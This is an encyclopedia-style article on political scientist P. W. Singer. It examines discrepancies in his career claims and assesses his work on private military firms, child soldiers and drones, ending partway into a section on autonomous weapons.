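# P. W. Singer: his career and his work on how war is changing

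## Education, posts and honours

Peter Warren Singer (born 1974) is an American political scientist who writes about changes in who fights wars, with what machines and under whose control. He publishes as P. W. Singer and is not the Australian moral philosopher Peter Singer, who wrote *Animal Liberation*. He has a doctorate from Harvard but has spent most of his career at public policy think tanks. He worked at the Brookings Institution in Washington from 2001 to 2014 and has been at New America, also in Washington, since then. He has also taught at Arizona State University since 2019. His seven main books, two of them novels, deal with private military companies, child soldiers, military robots, cybersecurity, social media and future wars.

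Most short accounts of his career repeat the wording of his own biographies. Some of that wording does not match what Brookings and the prize-givers announced at the time. The differences are small, but nearly all of them favour him.

### Princeton, the Balkans and Harvard

Singer earned his bachelor's degree from Princeton's Woodrow Wilson School of Public and International Affairs in 1997. Some of his early work related to the wars in the former Yugoslavia. In 1995 he earned a certificate in conflict resolution at a centre in Schlaining, Austria, and did field research in Hungary and Slovenia. In 1996 and 1997 he worked part-time for the International Peace Academy, a New York institute, on a peacebuilding project for the United Nations that took him to Bosnia-Herzegovina and Croatia. Most of the dates for his early career come from his curriculum vitae, the Brookings Institution's *P.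 W. Singer*, which he last updated in January 2014.

Singer found his first subject on that trip. In *Warfare under the radar*, a profile for Princeton's alumni magazine, Christopher Shea (2016) recounts how Singer noticed that "the entire military balance" in the region depended on one private American company, Military Professional Resources Inc., which was training the Bosnian army.

As a doctoral student he worked on the region again, this time from Washington. In the summers of 1998 and 1999 he was an action officer, a staff member who handles particular files, on the Balkans Task Force in the Office of the Secretary of Defense, the civilian staff at the top of the Pentagon. He covered Bosnia, the diplomatic observer mission in Kosovo, and the Stability Pact, an international plan for rebuilding south-eastern Europe. By his own account he represented the office at the Pact's summit in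 Sarajevo, which 30 heads of state attended. His later biographies mention the task force but not that it was summer work. Shea's description is fairer, that he "worked briefly at the Pentagon".

From 1999 to 2001 Singer held a doctoral fellowship at the Belfer Center for Science and International Affairs, a research centre in Harvard's Kennedy School. He received his PhD in Government, Harvard's name for political science, in 2001. According to his CV, he also won the university's Charles Sumner Dissertation Prize. His research on private military firms became his first book.

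### Brookings, 2001 to 2014

Singer joined Brookings in 2001 as a national security fellow. A fellow at a think tank is a staff researcher or sometimes a visiting one. A senior fellow holds a senior research post, roughly equivalent to a full professorship but usually without students.

The first programme Singer ran at Brookings was the Project on US Policy towards the Islamic World, which had little to do with the subjects that made his name. It was part of the Saban Center, the institution's Middle East unit, and he directed it from 2003 to 2006. He had introduced some of its themes in October 2002, a year after the September 11 attacks, in an analysis paper on the dilemmas of American policy towards Muslim countries. The project brought in visiting fellows, published papers and books, and ran a task force for policymakers. During the same period, Singer worked as an analyst for Oxford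 Analytica, a British consultancy, and continued to write about private military firms and child soldiers.

The most visible part of the project was the US-Islamic World Forum, a conference of American and Muslim leaders. Singer organised the 2004 meeting in Doha, Qatar. The Brookings Institution's *Flynt Leverett and Peter W. Singer Named Senior Fellows* (2005) ranked it among the largest conferences in the institution's history. In the same announcement, James Steinberg, who then ran foreign policy studies at Brookings, credited Singer with a "key role" in shaping its strategies for improving relations with Muslim states and communities. Singer writes in his CV that he led fundraising that raised over $12 million for the project's activities and for the first Brookings office outside the United States. Steinberg praised his leadership but did not mention a sum.

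Brookings announced Singer's promotion to senior fellow on 22 February 2005, later than his CV suggests. The CV gives his title as "Senior Fellow and Director" for the whole period from 2003 to 2006, but Brookings still called him a national security fellow in July 2004, in *Brookings Books Honored for Excellence and Research Contributions* (2004). Singer was born in 1974, so he was 30 or 31 on the day of the announcement. That is consistent with the age of 30 given by Shea, but not with an age of 29.

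His biographies go further and call him the youngest scholar ever to become a senior fellow at Brookings. This may well be true, but Brookings did not mention it in the announcement, where one would expect to find it, and checking it would require the ages of every senior fellow since the institution's early years. Later biographies also extend the period covered, which implies that nobody younger has been appointed in the meantime. CableLabs' *P.W. Singer*, a speaker's biography that the cable industry's research laboratory posted in 2014, calls him the youngest in a "95-year history". The Carnegie Council's *P. W. Singer* has "almost 100 year", and *Full Site Text*, the plain-text edition of his website from June 2026, gives the figure as 102.

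There is a similar problem with the defence programme he ran after 2006. His CV lists him as director of the "21st Century Security and Intelligence Center" from 2006 onwards, but Brookings did not launch that centre until 12 March 2013, with Singer as founding director. The press release *Brookings Launches the Center for 21st Century Security and Intelligence (21CSI)* (2013) lists the 21st Century Defense Initiative as an earlier project that he had founded and managed. He was still director of the Initiative when Shea interviewed him in September 2012. Going by his CV, he led the Initiative from 2006, then the Center from March 2013, but he listed both posts under the Center's name.

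The Center also had a wider scope than the Initiative. Michael O'Hanlon led its defence policy team, which seems to have continued the older programme. Alongside it Brookings set up an intelligence project under Bruce Riedel, a 30-year veteran of the intelligence community, an arms control initiative under the former diplomat Steven Pifer, and a cybersecurity project around Ian Wallace, who had worked on cyber strategy at the British Ministry of Defence. Singer also says in his CV that he "grew" the programme from 2 people to a research centre of 36. Some of that growth probably came from regrouping existing staff, since Strobe Talbott, then the president of Brookings, said at the launch that the Center would bring together scholars already working there and add new ones.

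### New America and Arizona State

Singer left Brookings in 2014, the year after the Center opened. He probably left in the second half of the year, because his CV still lists him there in January and so does the biography that CableLabs put online in June. Conference biographies are often out of date, though, so he could have moved a little earlier. The Brookings Institution's *Peter W. Singer* now lists him as a former expert.

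New America's *Peter Warren Singer* lists his title at the new institute as "Strategist & Senior Fellow". Unlike "senior fellow", "strategist" has no fixed meaning among think tanks.

In April 2019 Arizona State University announced Singer as a new professor of practice. American universities give this title to people whose professional experience qualifies them to teach, and the post is usually outside the tenure track, the path to a permanent academic job. Singer's post is in the School of Politics and Global Studies, and he also belongs to the university's Center on the Future of War. ASU News' *Cybersecurity expert joins ASU as professor of practice* reported that he had come to campus that semester to film a course for an online master's degree in global security. He told the university he liked the degree because it was trying to approach core issues "in a new way". In June 2026 his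 website still listed his New America and Arizona State posts, along with his role as a founder of the company Useful Fiction.

### The seven books

Singer wrote his first three books alone and the next four with co-authors.

| Book | Year | Co-author | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Corporate Warriors: The Rise of the Privatized Military Industry* | 2003 | none | non-fiction |
| *Children at War* | 2005 | none | non-fiction |
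| *Wired for War: The Robotics Revolution and Conflict in the 21st Century* | 2009 | none | non-fiction |
| *Cybersecurity and Cyberwar: What Everyone Needs to Know* | 2014 | Allan Friedman | non-fiction |
| *Ghost Fleet: A Novel of the Next World War* | 2015 | August Cole | novel |
| *LikeWar: The Weaponization of Social Media* | 2018 | Emerson T. Brooking | non-fiction |
| *Burn-In: A Novel of the Real Robotic Revolution* | 2020 | August Cole | novel |

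Singer credits Cole and Brooking in the list of books on his website but leaves out Friedman, whom he also omits from his CV.

### Prizes and lists

Singer's best documented prize is the Gladys M. Kammerer Award, the American Political Science Association's annual award for the best book on US national policy, which *Corporate Warriors* won in 2004. Brookings reported the award that July, and Minnesota State University Moorhead's *Gladys M. Kammerer Award*, a list of winners since the 1970s, shows that Singer shared it with Gerry Mackie, who won for *Democracy Defended*. In his CV, Singer describes the prize correctly but doesn't mention that it was shared. His website describes it as "best book of the year" in one place and "best policy book of the year" in another. Only the second description is fair, because the association gives several book prizes. The Brookings release names three others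 from 2004, for books on Congress, cities and political organisations.

*Corporate Warriors* was also a finalist for the 2003 Lionel Gelber Prize, an award for books on international affairs that the Munk School at the University of Toronto now runs. The prize went to *America Unbound*, a study of George W. Bush's foreign policy by James Lindsay and Ivo Daalder, a colleague of Singer's at Brookings. The organisers' record, the Lionel Gelber Prize's *2003*, lists four other books on the shortlist, by Singer, Margaret MacMillan, Karl Meyer and Fareed Zakaria. Singer's phrase for being a finalist, "top five", is accurate if the winner is counted, but a reader could easily take it for a prize.

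The details of Singer's Robert F. Kennedy book award are less clear. Robert F. Kennedy Human Rights, a charity, started the award in 1980 with the proceeds of Arthur Schlesinger's biography of Kennedy. The charity says the award goes to a book that reflects Kennedy's purposes, including "his concern for the poor and the powerless". It confirms in *P.W. Singer* that he received the 2006 award for *Children at War*, but in *Nick Kotz* it also credits Kotz with the 2006 award, for a book on Lyndon Johnson and Martin Luther King. A copied encyclopedia entry, *Robert F. Kennedy Human Rights*, lists only the historian John Hope Franklin for that year. The entry is a weak source, but it draws attention to the last two words of the prize's name in Singer's CV, "Book of the Year Award, Distinguished Honors".

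Those words probably mean a second-tier honour. The next year the same organisation gave "distinguished honors" to Taylor Branch for *At Canaan's Edge*, as History News Network's *Taylor Branch* reported, but it lists Douglas Brinkley as the recipient of the 2007 award itself. If the 2006 awards worked the same way, Franklin won and the charity honoured Singer and perhaps Kotz beside him. This is an inference from Branch's case, and the charity's present wording doesn't make this distinction. Still, Singer himself once included the qualification, though he has since dropped it. His website lists only a "Book of the Year Award", at one point naming it after Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the senator's son.

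The main honour claimed for *Wired for War* is from the *Financial Times*, and the only evidence for it is Singer's own word, in three versions. The book is "Financial Times Book of the Year" in his CV, "Non-Fiction Book of the Year" on his website and "a non-fiction Book of the Year" in his CableLabs biography. The "a" matters because newspapers' books of the year are normally long lists of recommendations, and the most that can safely be concluded is that the book was on such a list. The claim that it was a *New York Times* bestseller has somewhat better support, because Brookings repeated it in 2013 and Shea also calls the book a best-seller.

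Nearly every biography of Singer lists three personal honours. *Foreign Policy* magazine named him, apparently in 2009, to its Top 100 Global Thinkers, a list of people whose ideas had most influenced the world that year. *Defense News*, a trade paper, included him among the 100 most influential people in defence. The Smithsonian Institution, with its National Portrait Gallery, named him one of the nation's 100 leading innovators. All three are plausible, but the evidence for them is his own biographies and copies of them by others. Arizona State University and New America both use almost exactly his wording, so their pages are not independent confirmation. The same caution applies to his place on CNN's "New Guard" of up-and-coming newsmakers and to his title of official "Mad Scientist", which the US Army's Training and Doctrine Command gives to outside experts on future war.

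Some smaller book honours are also supported only by Singer's own statements. For *LikeWar*, he lists an Amazon book of the year and a place among the best books of 2018 in the journal *Foreign Affairs*. For *Corporate Warriors*, he lists a place among *Businessweek*'s ten best summer reads and a 2004 Edward Said Book Award. The Said award calls for the most caution because it is missing from his 2014 CV, which includes even minor honours such as being the *Financial Times*' "Guru of the Week". Under *Corporate Warriors*, that CV lists the political scientists' award, the Gelber shortlist, the *Businessweek* selection and a book of the year from the magazine *Counterpunch*.

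## Private military firms and child soldiers

Singer's first two books grew out of the same research, which began with the American company he had noticed in Bosnia, Military Professional Resources Inc. (MPRI). The political science he knew did not account for such a company. When he proposed the subject for his dissertation in September 1997, a senior professor told him to quit graduate school and "become a screenwriter in Hollywood". Singer, the only source for this story, tells it in *Can't Win With 'Em, Can't Go To War Without 'Em* (2007), a Brookings policy paper, and again in Bernard, Nikolova and Silverman's *Interview with Peter W. Singer* (2012), where he says the professor was at Harvard.

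Cusumano and Kinsey's *Advancing private security studies*, a survey of the field, credits David Shearer with first treating the various private military companies as one phenomenon, in 1998, and Robert Mandel with writing the first academic monograph on them, shortly before Singer's. So the host of the Carnegie Council's *Corporate Warriors* (2005), a talk by Singer in New York, was wrong to introduce his book as the first publication on the industry. Earlier writers had mostly described single companies, usually in Africa, and Singer added a theory of the industry as a whole.

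### The firm and the mercenary

Singer published his theory of privatized military firms (PMFs) in *Corporate Warriors*, a 2001 article in the journal *International Security*, two years before his book of the same name. He defines PMFs as "profit-driven organizations that trade in professional services intricately linked to warfare". They sell combat, planning, intelligence, training and supply services, but not weapons.

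Singer uses "mercenary" to mean an individual who joins a loose band, fights for one client and wants cash. A private military firm (PMF) is a registered company with a permanent hierarchy. It advertises openly, can sell shares, and can work for several clients in several countries at once. Much of its work is not combat. Many PMF employees had been mercenaries, but Singer argues that the corporate structure changes how clients hire them and how they can affect a war.

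Singer sometimes overstated how new private military firms were. In McGarvey's interview *Outsourcing Private Ryan*, he called private companies providing military services "completely new". He was more careful in his article, where he wrote that hired forces were normal for most of history and that the Dutch and English East India Companies commanded armies and minted their own money.

Singer names three causes for the rise of private military firms. First, the end of the Cold War left a gap in security. The world's armies shed more than 6 million people in the 1990s, and some elite units, such as South Africa's 32nd Battalion, went into business almost intact. The great powers also lost interest in supporting weak governments. Second, warfare changed. Rich armies came to depend on civilian technicians, while cheap small arms allowed almost any group with money to fight, often over mines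 or drugs. Third, privatization became fashionable, and governments that had already contracted out prisons and welfare programmes began to do the same with military work.

He sorts the firms by how close they come to the fighting:

- **Provider firms** fight or command troops. Executive Outcomes, a South African company, fought in Angola and Sierra Leone, where it stopped at least two coups in 1996. Singer also reports a suspicion that it helped to push out the Sierra Leonean leader who had hired it, but his source is confidential interviews.
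- **Consultant firms** train and advise, and leave the fighting to the client. MPRI could call on more than 12,000 former officers. Moderate Arab states paid for its work in Bosnia because they wanted to counter Iranian influence there without sending soldiers of their own.
- **Support firms** handle supply, transport and repairs. Brown & Root, a division of Halliburton, supported American forces in Somalia, Haiti, Rwanda and Bosnia, and then won a $1 billion contract for Kosovo.

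Including support firms makes the industry look very large. Singer estimated its revenue at up to $100 billion a year, based on press reports and correspondence with investment analysts. He gave the same estimate in 2005, after the Iraq war had greatly enlarged the market, so the figure is best treated as a rough guess.

### Contracts, law and the state

Most of the dangers Singer describes come from the contract between a government and the firm it hires. The government cannot easily monitor the firm in a war zone, and the firm may earn more from a long war than a short one. Ethiopia leased a small air force from the Russian company Sukhoi for its war with Eritrea, and some observers complained that the pilots rarely engaged the enemy's planes. A firm can also leave, as Gurkha Security Guards did in Sierra Leone after rebels killed its commander. Poor governments have tried to keep firms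 loyal by paying them in mining or oil rights, which Singer calls a "Faustian bargain" because the country loses the resource for good.

It is legally unclear who is responsible for punishing employees of private military firms who commit crimes. The state where they work is usually weak, which is why it hired the firm, and the firm is unlikely to hand its employees over to that state's courts.

Singer speaks of a "gradual breakdown" of the state's monopoly on force but does not think the state is disappearing. Private military firms can strengthen a government as well as undermine it. In 1997 Papua New Guinea hired the British firm Sandline to defeat a rebellion after Australia had refused to help. The country's own army, unpaid for months, mutinied over the contract, and the government fell.

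Singer offers these points as hypotheses, and several of his examples rest on rumour. Later research supports some of the hypotheses. Akcinaroglu and Radziszewski (2013), in *Private Military Companies, Opportunities, and Termination of Civil Wars in Africa*, argue that firms without competitors can profit by underperforming and staying longer, as Singer suspected. But they find that firms paid in mining rights have good reason to end a war quickly, because extraction is more profitable in peacetime. The Faustian bargain may therefore shorten the war even if the country loses its mines. The same researchers reported in *Private Military & Security Companies, Conflict Complexity, and Peace Duration* (2020) that training by firms helped peace to last after wars with few rebel groups and no terrorism, but not after more complicated wars.

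The industry's advocates say that reputation keeps firms honest, because a company that breaks contracts or works for criminals will lose future business. They also say that respectable firms work only for respectable governments. Singer replies that one large payment can outweigh a reputation, and that firms have worked for rebels and drug cartels. One Israeli company, Hod Hahanit, trained Colombian paramilitaries who later took part in the assassination of two presidential candidates. The two sides are closer on regulation. In "The dogs of war need a tight leash", a 2005 review of the book in *Times Higher Education*, Paul Cornish of Chatham House noted that the more far-sighted firms were themselves asking to be regulated.

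### Blackwater in Iraq

On 16 September 2007, guards from the American firm Blackwater opened fire in a crowded Baghdad square while protecting a State Department convoy. In his policy paper, whose preface he dated five days later, Singer put the reported civilian death toll at 20. In an October article, *Sure, He's Got Guns for Hire. But They're Just Not Worth It* (2007), he cited hospital records showing at least 14 deaths. The figure in later accounts is usually 17.

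Blackwater easily fits Singer's definition of a private military firm. It was a registered company with a government contract, and it counts as a provider firm because its men carried out armed missions in a combat zone, although it called its work security. In 2001, Singer had mostly left open whether such firms were useful. He now argued that they were harming the American war effort, even when they did exactly what their contracts required.

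Singer argued that a counterinsurgency depends on winning over the population, but a firm guarding an official is paid only to deliver that person alive. Contractors' convoys in Iraq therefore drove on the wrong side of the road, rammed cars and fired warning shots. Drivers they forced off the road told friends and family that "the Americans" had nearly killed them, because Iraqis did not distinguish contractors from soldiers. In 2005 an American general counted twelve shootings by contractors around Baghdad in two months, in which at least six Iraqis died. Supply contracts rewarded bigger bases and more convoys, which cut troops off from the population and gave insurgents more to attack. Contractors had also let politicians avoid sending more troops. Singer wanted the government to take back armed escort work, among other roles.

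Singer's argument about incentives is convincing, and several American officers made it before he did. The paper lacks a proper comparison between contractors and soldiers doing the same job. It comes closest when it cites the account of a former official who had travelled with both and remembered the soldiers drinking tea with Iraqis. McFate (2019), in *Mercenaries and War*, points to Haditha, where US Marines killed 24 unarmed civilians in 2005, and calls it prejudice to treat contractors as more murderous than soldiers. That is a fair answer to anyone who blames the men, but it does not refute Singer's point about contracts. His complaint about impunity is harder to assess now, because an American jury convicted four of the Blackwater guards in 2014 and President Trump pardoned them in 2020.

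Singer's tone had also changed. In the 2001 article he thanked Doug Brooks, an advocate for the industry. In the 2007 policy paper he quoted Brooks, by then the head of the industry's trade association, in a section called "The Pushers", and compared America's use of contractors to an addiction. That month Harper's, in *Can't Win With 'Em, Can't Go to War Without 'Em* (2007), praised his writing as "nuanced and detached", which describes the 2001 article better than the policy paper.

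### Wagner and the limits of the definition

Russia's Wagner Group is a more difficult case. In February 2018, according to McFate, some 500 of its fighters attacked American commandos at a gas plant in Syria with tanks and artillery, and held out against air strikes for four hours. Wagner worked in several countries and sold training as well as combat. Syria offered oil and mining rights to companies that recovered territory, and one of these companies, Evro Polis, hired Wagner to take oil fields from Islamic State. Singer had described this kind of deal in his 2001 article as "strategic privatization", in which a government sells an asset that its enemy holds, so that the firm has to fight for its pay.

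But Wagner did not compete openly for clients, and for years the Russian government denied any link to it. It was more a tool of the state than an independent business, a distinction missing from Singer's three types. In June 2023 it also turned on the government, when its fighters seized a Russian military headquarters and marched towards Moscow. Singer had warned that a provider firm might turn on its client, though he had weak and failed states in mind.

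McFate rejects the distinction between contractors and mercenaries. He argues that the newer labels are euphemisms and that anyone with the skills for one job can do the other. This is true of individuals, but Singer's claim was about organisations. Others keep the distinction and add a category. Robin van der Lugt's study, summarised in the Geneva Academy's *New Publication Examines the Effects of Private Military and Security Companies*, uses the term "proxy military companies" for a small group on the border between business, militia and mercenary band. This seems the better solution because it addresses Wagner's relation to the state, which is what sets it apart from Blackwater.

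Another weakness of the three types is that many firms belong to more than one. Brailey (2024) objects in *Conceptualising Non-State Security* that companies offer several services at once, change them over time and have reasons to hide them. Singer's own material supports this objection. Brailey's summary of the book lists DynCorp as a consultant firm, but in the article its employees fly helicopter gunships in Colombia and exchange fire with rebels. Singer could reply, as he told his New York audience, that what matters is what a company does, not what it calls itself, but he would then have to classify contracts rather than companies.

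In *The Market for Force* (2005), the other standard work of the period, Deborah Avant asks when states gain or lose control by hiring private military firms. She argues that this depends largely on the state. A state with strong institutions can buy extra capability and still direct it, although power tends to shift from the legislature to the executive. A weak state has more to gain militarily but is less able to control the forces it hires. Singer had noted both outcomes, in Sierra Leone and Papua New Guinea, but he explained them mainly by the type of firm, when it arrived and how its pay and equipment compared with those of local soldiers. Avant's account probably applies to more cases, since the same firm can behave very differently under different governments.

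Brailey's thesis instead derives its categories from data, using k-means clustering, a method that sorts cases into a chosen number of groups with similar members. He compared organisations by size, lifespan, services and countries of operation, and got four groups: private military companies, private security companies, large defence contractors and small mercenary outfits. The last group is some support for Singer, because the loose bands separate from the companies even when nobody sorts them by hand, but Singer's provider, consultant and support types do not reappear. The method is limited by its reliance on public information about secretive organisations. In 2026 Brailey published a new typology in *Conceptualizing private military and security companies*, an article in the journal *Conflict Management and Peace Science*. Applying it to existing data on how wars end, he found that private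 security companies largely accounted for the earlier results, while the effect of private military companies was unclear. If he is right, it can be misleading to treat the industry as one thing, as Singer's broad definition encourages.

### *Children at War*

While studying private firms in West Africa, Singer found that a government had hired a company to fight rebels who were mostly abducted children. Child soldiers became the subject of his book *Children at War* (2005). He set out its argument that February in another New York talk, also titled *Children at War* (2005), at the Carnegie Council.

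Singer's main claim is that child soldiering is "a thought-out strategy" and not just a by-product of chaos. Leaders choose children because they are cheap, easy to control and, in the leaders' eyes, expendable. The leaders also have methods for turning children into fighters. The Lord's Resistance Army in Uganda forced abducted children to kill someone, often from their own village, and then told them they could never go home. The Tamil Tigers in Sri Lanka put recruits through four months of drill, weapons training and political lectures. Other groups used drugs, which dulled fear and made the children dependent.

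He again names three causes for the use of child soldiers. Poverty, war and AIDS had left millions of children orphaned or homeless, so there were many to recruit. Light weapons made them useful, since a ten-year-old can learn to fire an AK-47 in about half an hour. And in failed states, leaders could profit from war without any popular cause. His main example is Charles Taylor, who invaded Liberia with about 125 adult followers, built an army of thousands largely from children, and became president. Child recruitment also makes wars harder to end. Sierra Leone's rebels were beaten twice, but each time the surviving leaders went back to the jungle and rebuilt their force.

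If recruiting children is a strategy, condemning it is not enough. Singer says campaigners had been trying to "shame the shameless". He wanted governments to deter recruiters by prosecuting them and acting against the businesses that traded with them. He also wanted more aid for orphans and controls on the trade in small arms. He thought soldiers needed training and non-lethal weapons for facing armed children, and that former child soldiers needed far more help. The first UN mission to Sierra Leone had one child psychologist for an estimated 15,000 to 20,000 former child soldiers.

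In 2012 the International Criminal Court convicted the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga of recruiting and using children, and a special court convicted Taylor of crimes that included the use of child soldiers in Sierra Leone. It is hard to establish whether these convictions deterred anyone else.

### The 300,000 estimate and David Rosen's objections

Singer told his audience that an estimated 300,000 children were serving as active combatants, with another half-million in armed forces not at war. He did not say who had made the estimate. Campaigners and UN officials had been using the 300,000 figure since the late 1990s, and it was not based on a count. The cases he mentioned, Sierra Leone, Afghanistan and the Lord's Resistance Army at its peak, add up to about 42,000 at most, and the war in Sierra Leone was already over. Large numbers in Myanmar, Colombia and Congo could close some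 of the gap. But a figure that stayed the same for years, while several wars ended, cannot support his statement that the use of child soldiers was "only growing".

The anthropologist David Rosen, in *Armies of the Young* (2005), disputes the history behind Singer's argument. Singer calls children "mere footnotes" in 4,000 years of warfare and cites the 247 cadets who fought at New Market in the American Civil War as an exception. Rosen answers that boys served in large numbers in earlier Western armies, including those of the Civil War. He says the idea that childhood ends at 18 everywhere is recent and has been promoted by humanitarian groups, and he thinks it hides the choices that young people make. His cases include Jewish teenagers who joined the partisans against the Nazis, for whom fighting was often the best chance of survival.

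Singer answered objections to the age limit of 18 by saying that more than 190 countries had accepted it in a treaty. He added that he was not talking about recruits of seventeen and a half anyway, because a fifth of armed groups used children under 12. This second point is strong, but the first is weaker because the treaty is evidently the 1989 Convention on the Rights of the Child, which defines children as people under 18 but bars only those under 15 from fighting. A protocol of 2000 raised the age for direct combat to 18 and still let national armies accept younger volunteers. Singer himself complained when campaigners listed American recruits of seventeen alongside the Lord's Resistance Army. His argument works best for young and abducted children, while Rosen's works best for older teenagers who fight for a cause.

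The United Nations' *Children and armed conflict* (2026) gives the most recent UN figure, 6,607 verified cases of recruitment and use in 2025. This is much lower than 300,000, but the two figures measure different things. The UN total covers only cases that its staff could confirm that year and, according to the report, does not show the full scale. Funding cuts and the withdrawal of peacekeepers have made cases harder to verify. In the same year, 13,112 children who had been with armed forces or groups received protection or help in returning to civilian life, about twice the number of verified cases.

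Singer's estimate was for active combatants, while the UN also counts cooks, porters and others in support roles. In Afghanistan, the Central African Republic and Colombia, the UN verified the recruitment of 809 children in 2025 and recorded 184 of them, fewer than a quarter, in combat roles.

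## Robots, AI and the decision to use force

Singer had studied private military firms, which let a government go to war without sending many of its own soldiers. He next studied unmanned systems, which can do the same. These are vehicles and weapons with no person aboard, which someone steers from a distance or which partly steer themselves. He did this work at the 21st Century Defense Initiative, the programme he directed at Brookings from 2006.

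### The Initiative and *Wired for War*

Singer wrote in his Brookings CV that the programme's purpose was "exploring changes in war and implications for American security". The programme offered fellowships to military officers and ran a series of talks. Much of its work was ordinary Washington defence policy. In January 2012 Singer wrote a report for it on preserving the American arms industry, and in July he wrote another on the difficulty of predicting how many defence jobs automatic budget cuts would eliminate.

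Singer also wanted to spot new weapons early. In 2012 he told Bernard and colleagues that he was looking for technologies at the stage the Predator, the best-known American drone, had reached in 1995. He was asking scientists, military laboratory directors and people at companies like Google what was coming, and then how armed forces might use it. After that he planned to discuss the results with ethicists, lawyers and religious leaders. He had found humanitarian organisations unwilling to discuss the Predator even when it was already in use.

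Singer's best-known work of these years, *Wired for War* (2009), drew on interviews with engineers, scientists, officers, drone crews and aid organisations. When he asked for a historical parallel to military robots, engineers suggested the horseless carriage of 1910, while some scientists feared they were repeating the development of the atomic bomb. One drone pilot told him the work was "like a video game", and another described watching Americans die on a screen and then going to a PTA meeting. The interviews gave the book a wide range of perspectives, but they cannot show how common these experiences were.

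The book describes how enlisted men with poor school records could do work from Nevada that the Air Force had once kept for fighter pilots. In a profile on The Network Portrait, Singer called this "a breakpoint in history", since the most dangerous part of such a person's day is the drive to and from work. Live video also let senior officers, whom Singer called "tactical generals", watch a firefight from far away and give orders that a captain would once have given. One four-star general told him proudly that he had watched drone footage for two hours and then chosen the size of the bomb himself.

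Singer was sceptical about the phrase "human in the loop", which means that a person must approve each attack. He accepted that the drones of the time worked this way, but argued that in faster systems the person's role was shrinking to a veto, which people seldom use against a computer. One of his main examples was the USS *Vincennes*, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed all 290 people aboard. In Singer's account, the ship's computer had labelled the plane a fighter and nobody in the command crew challenged it. The Navy's investigation found that the system had correctly recorded the plane climbing, while crew members under stress reported that it was descending. The case therefore illustrates human error under stress at least as much as trust in machines.

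### Drones and democracy

Singer (2012) set out his most disputed argument in *Do Drones Undermine Democracy?*, a *New York Times* article. Its premise is that citizens of a democracy restrain war because they bear its burdens, in money and in their children's lives. The United States has removed most of those burdens. It ended the draft, and under 0.5% of adults now serve on active duty. It no longer raises war taxes or sells war bonds, which 85 million Americans bought during the Second World War. The use of contractors hides part of the remaining effort. Drones remove what Singer considers the last political barrier, the letter of condolence to a dead soldier's family. He concludes that leaders use force more readily and that Congress and the public debate it less, though he wrote that he supported most of the drone strikes.

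His main evidence was the CIA's campaign in Pakistan. By September 2012 he had counted nearly 350 drone strikes there and almost 50 in Yemen, and Congress had never voted on the Pakistan campaign. Micah Zenko of the Council on Foreign Relations, who had studied how the United States had used force short of war since 1982, agreed that drones made a difference. He told Shea that piloted aircraft could in theory have carried out the Pakistan strikes, but they would have needed escorts and rescue teams, and "you just wouldn't do it."

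*The Silence and the Drones* (2012), a reply to Singer on the website of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues instead that the United States used drones in Pakistan because they were what the Pakistani government appeared to accept. This is a good objection for Yemen and Somalia, where American forces also used cruise missiles, naval guns and piloted aircraft. It is less convincing for Pakistan, where drones may have been acceptable partly because no American pilot could be captured there.

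Libya was a stronger case for Singer because the operation was not covert. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires a president who sends forces into hostilities to get approval from Congress within 60 days. In 2011 the Obama administration continued the operation past that limit and argued that the law did not apply, partly because there was no serious threat of American casualties. When Libyan forces shot down an unmanned Navy helicopter that June, the newspapers hardly noticed. Singer later overstated how many drone strikes followed the deadline. His article counts at least 146 from 23 April, about four weeks before the deadline, but three months later he told Bernard and colleagues that all 146 came after it.

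Michael O'Hanlon, a colleague of Singer's at Brookings, considered the 1990s "in many ways a more troublesome decade". He told Shea that American leaders had tried to fight without casualties in Bosnia and Kosovo. They kept bomber crews above the range of anti-aircraft weapons, which made the bombing somewhat less accurate. In Iraq, by contrast, 6,000 soldiers and marines retook Fallujah house by house. Fallujah shows that Americans would still accept casualties, but Singer was worried about smaller campaigns that nobody had to defend in Congress. Kosovo is harder to reconcile with his argument, because President Clinton kept that air war going for 78 days without a specific authorisation, using piloted aircraft.

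Still, the argument about Libya set a precedent, as Singer had feared. In autumn 2025 the Trump administration told Congress that the 60-day limit did not cover its attacks on boats it accused of smuggling drugs. It said that drones carried out most of the strikes and that the boats' crews could not endanger Americans. This time there was a debate, and the Senate narrowly voted down a resolution to stop the attacks.

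The premise that the public used to hold leaders back is the weakest part of the argument. As the CNAS reply points out, the United States fought several undeclared wars before it first declared one in 1812, and the Navy and Marines have long fought small wars abroad with little political damage. Peter Feaver, a political scientist who worked in the Clinton and George W. Bush White Houses, also doubted that officials had become careless. He told Shea that even when they were wrong, "they were wary and not cavalier". But Feaver left the White House in 2007, before most of the drone strikes, and his research with Christopher Gelpi partly supports Singer. They found that the United States was somewhat less willing to start using force when more of its political leaders were veterans, though it used more force once it had begun.

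In *Bad Predator?* (2012), a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, Charli Carpenter broke Singer's article into five causal claims and found none of them proven. One was that remote weapons make conflict more likely. Proving this would require comparing countries that have them with countries that don't. Carpenter also noted that Singer's earlier work on private firms had found civilians taking over military roles independently of drones.

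Walsh and Schulzke (2015), in *The Ethics of Drone Strikes*, tested part of the argument on more than 3,000 Americans. Each read an invented news story about a planned attack in Yemen. The means of attack (drones, piloted aircraft or ground troops) and its purpose, such as counterterrorism or stopping mass killings, varied between stories. Readers were more willing to support drone strikes than ground attacks whatever the purpose, but the difference was small, about the same as the difference in support between men and women. Walsh and Schulzke concluded that Singer's prediction was "probably too strong".

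Even that small effect may come from the experiment's design. Participants who learn that a president has chosen drones may assume that the mission is too dangerous for troops, so they are no longer judging the same mission. For *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force* (2020), researchers repeated the experiment three times and told participants that the weather had decided the choice. Support for drones and for ground troops no longer differed. These results count against the idea that drones make the public keener on war, but they have little bearing on Singer's more serious charge that leaders with drones can avoid asking the public at all.

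Lower barriers to war are not always bad. Bradley Strawser, a philosopher at the Naval Postgraduate School, asked Shea to imagine a justified rescue that a government refuses to attempt because it might lose too many pilots. Rwanda in 1994 is the usual example, but the Canadian commander there had asked for a couple of thousand troops, and armed aircraft probably could not have replaced them. Unmanned aircraft can also make it easier to avoid fighting. When Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying the expected deaths would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

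### Responsibility for autonomous weapons

Unlike a remotely piloted drone, an autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further human action once someone has switched it on. Singer sees one clear advantage in sending a robot into a room instead of a soldier. The robot can wait to find out whether a man is holding a rifle or a camera, because nobody dies if the man shoots first.

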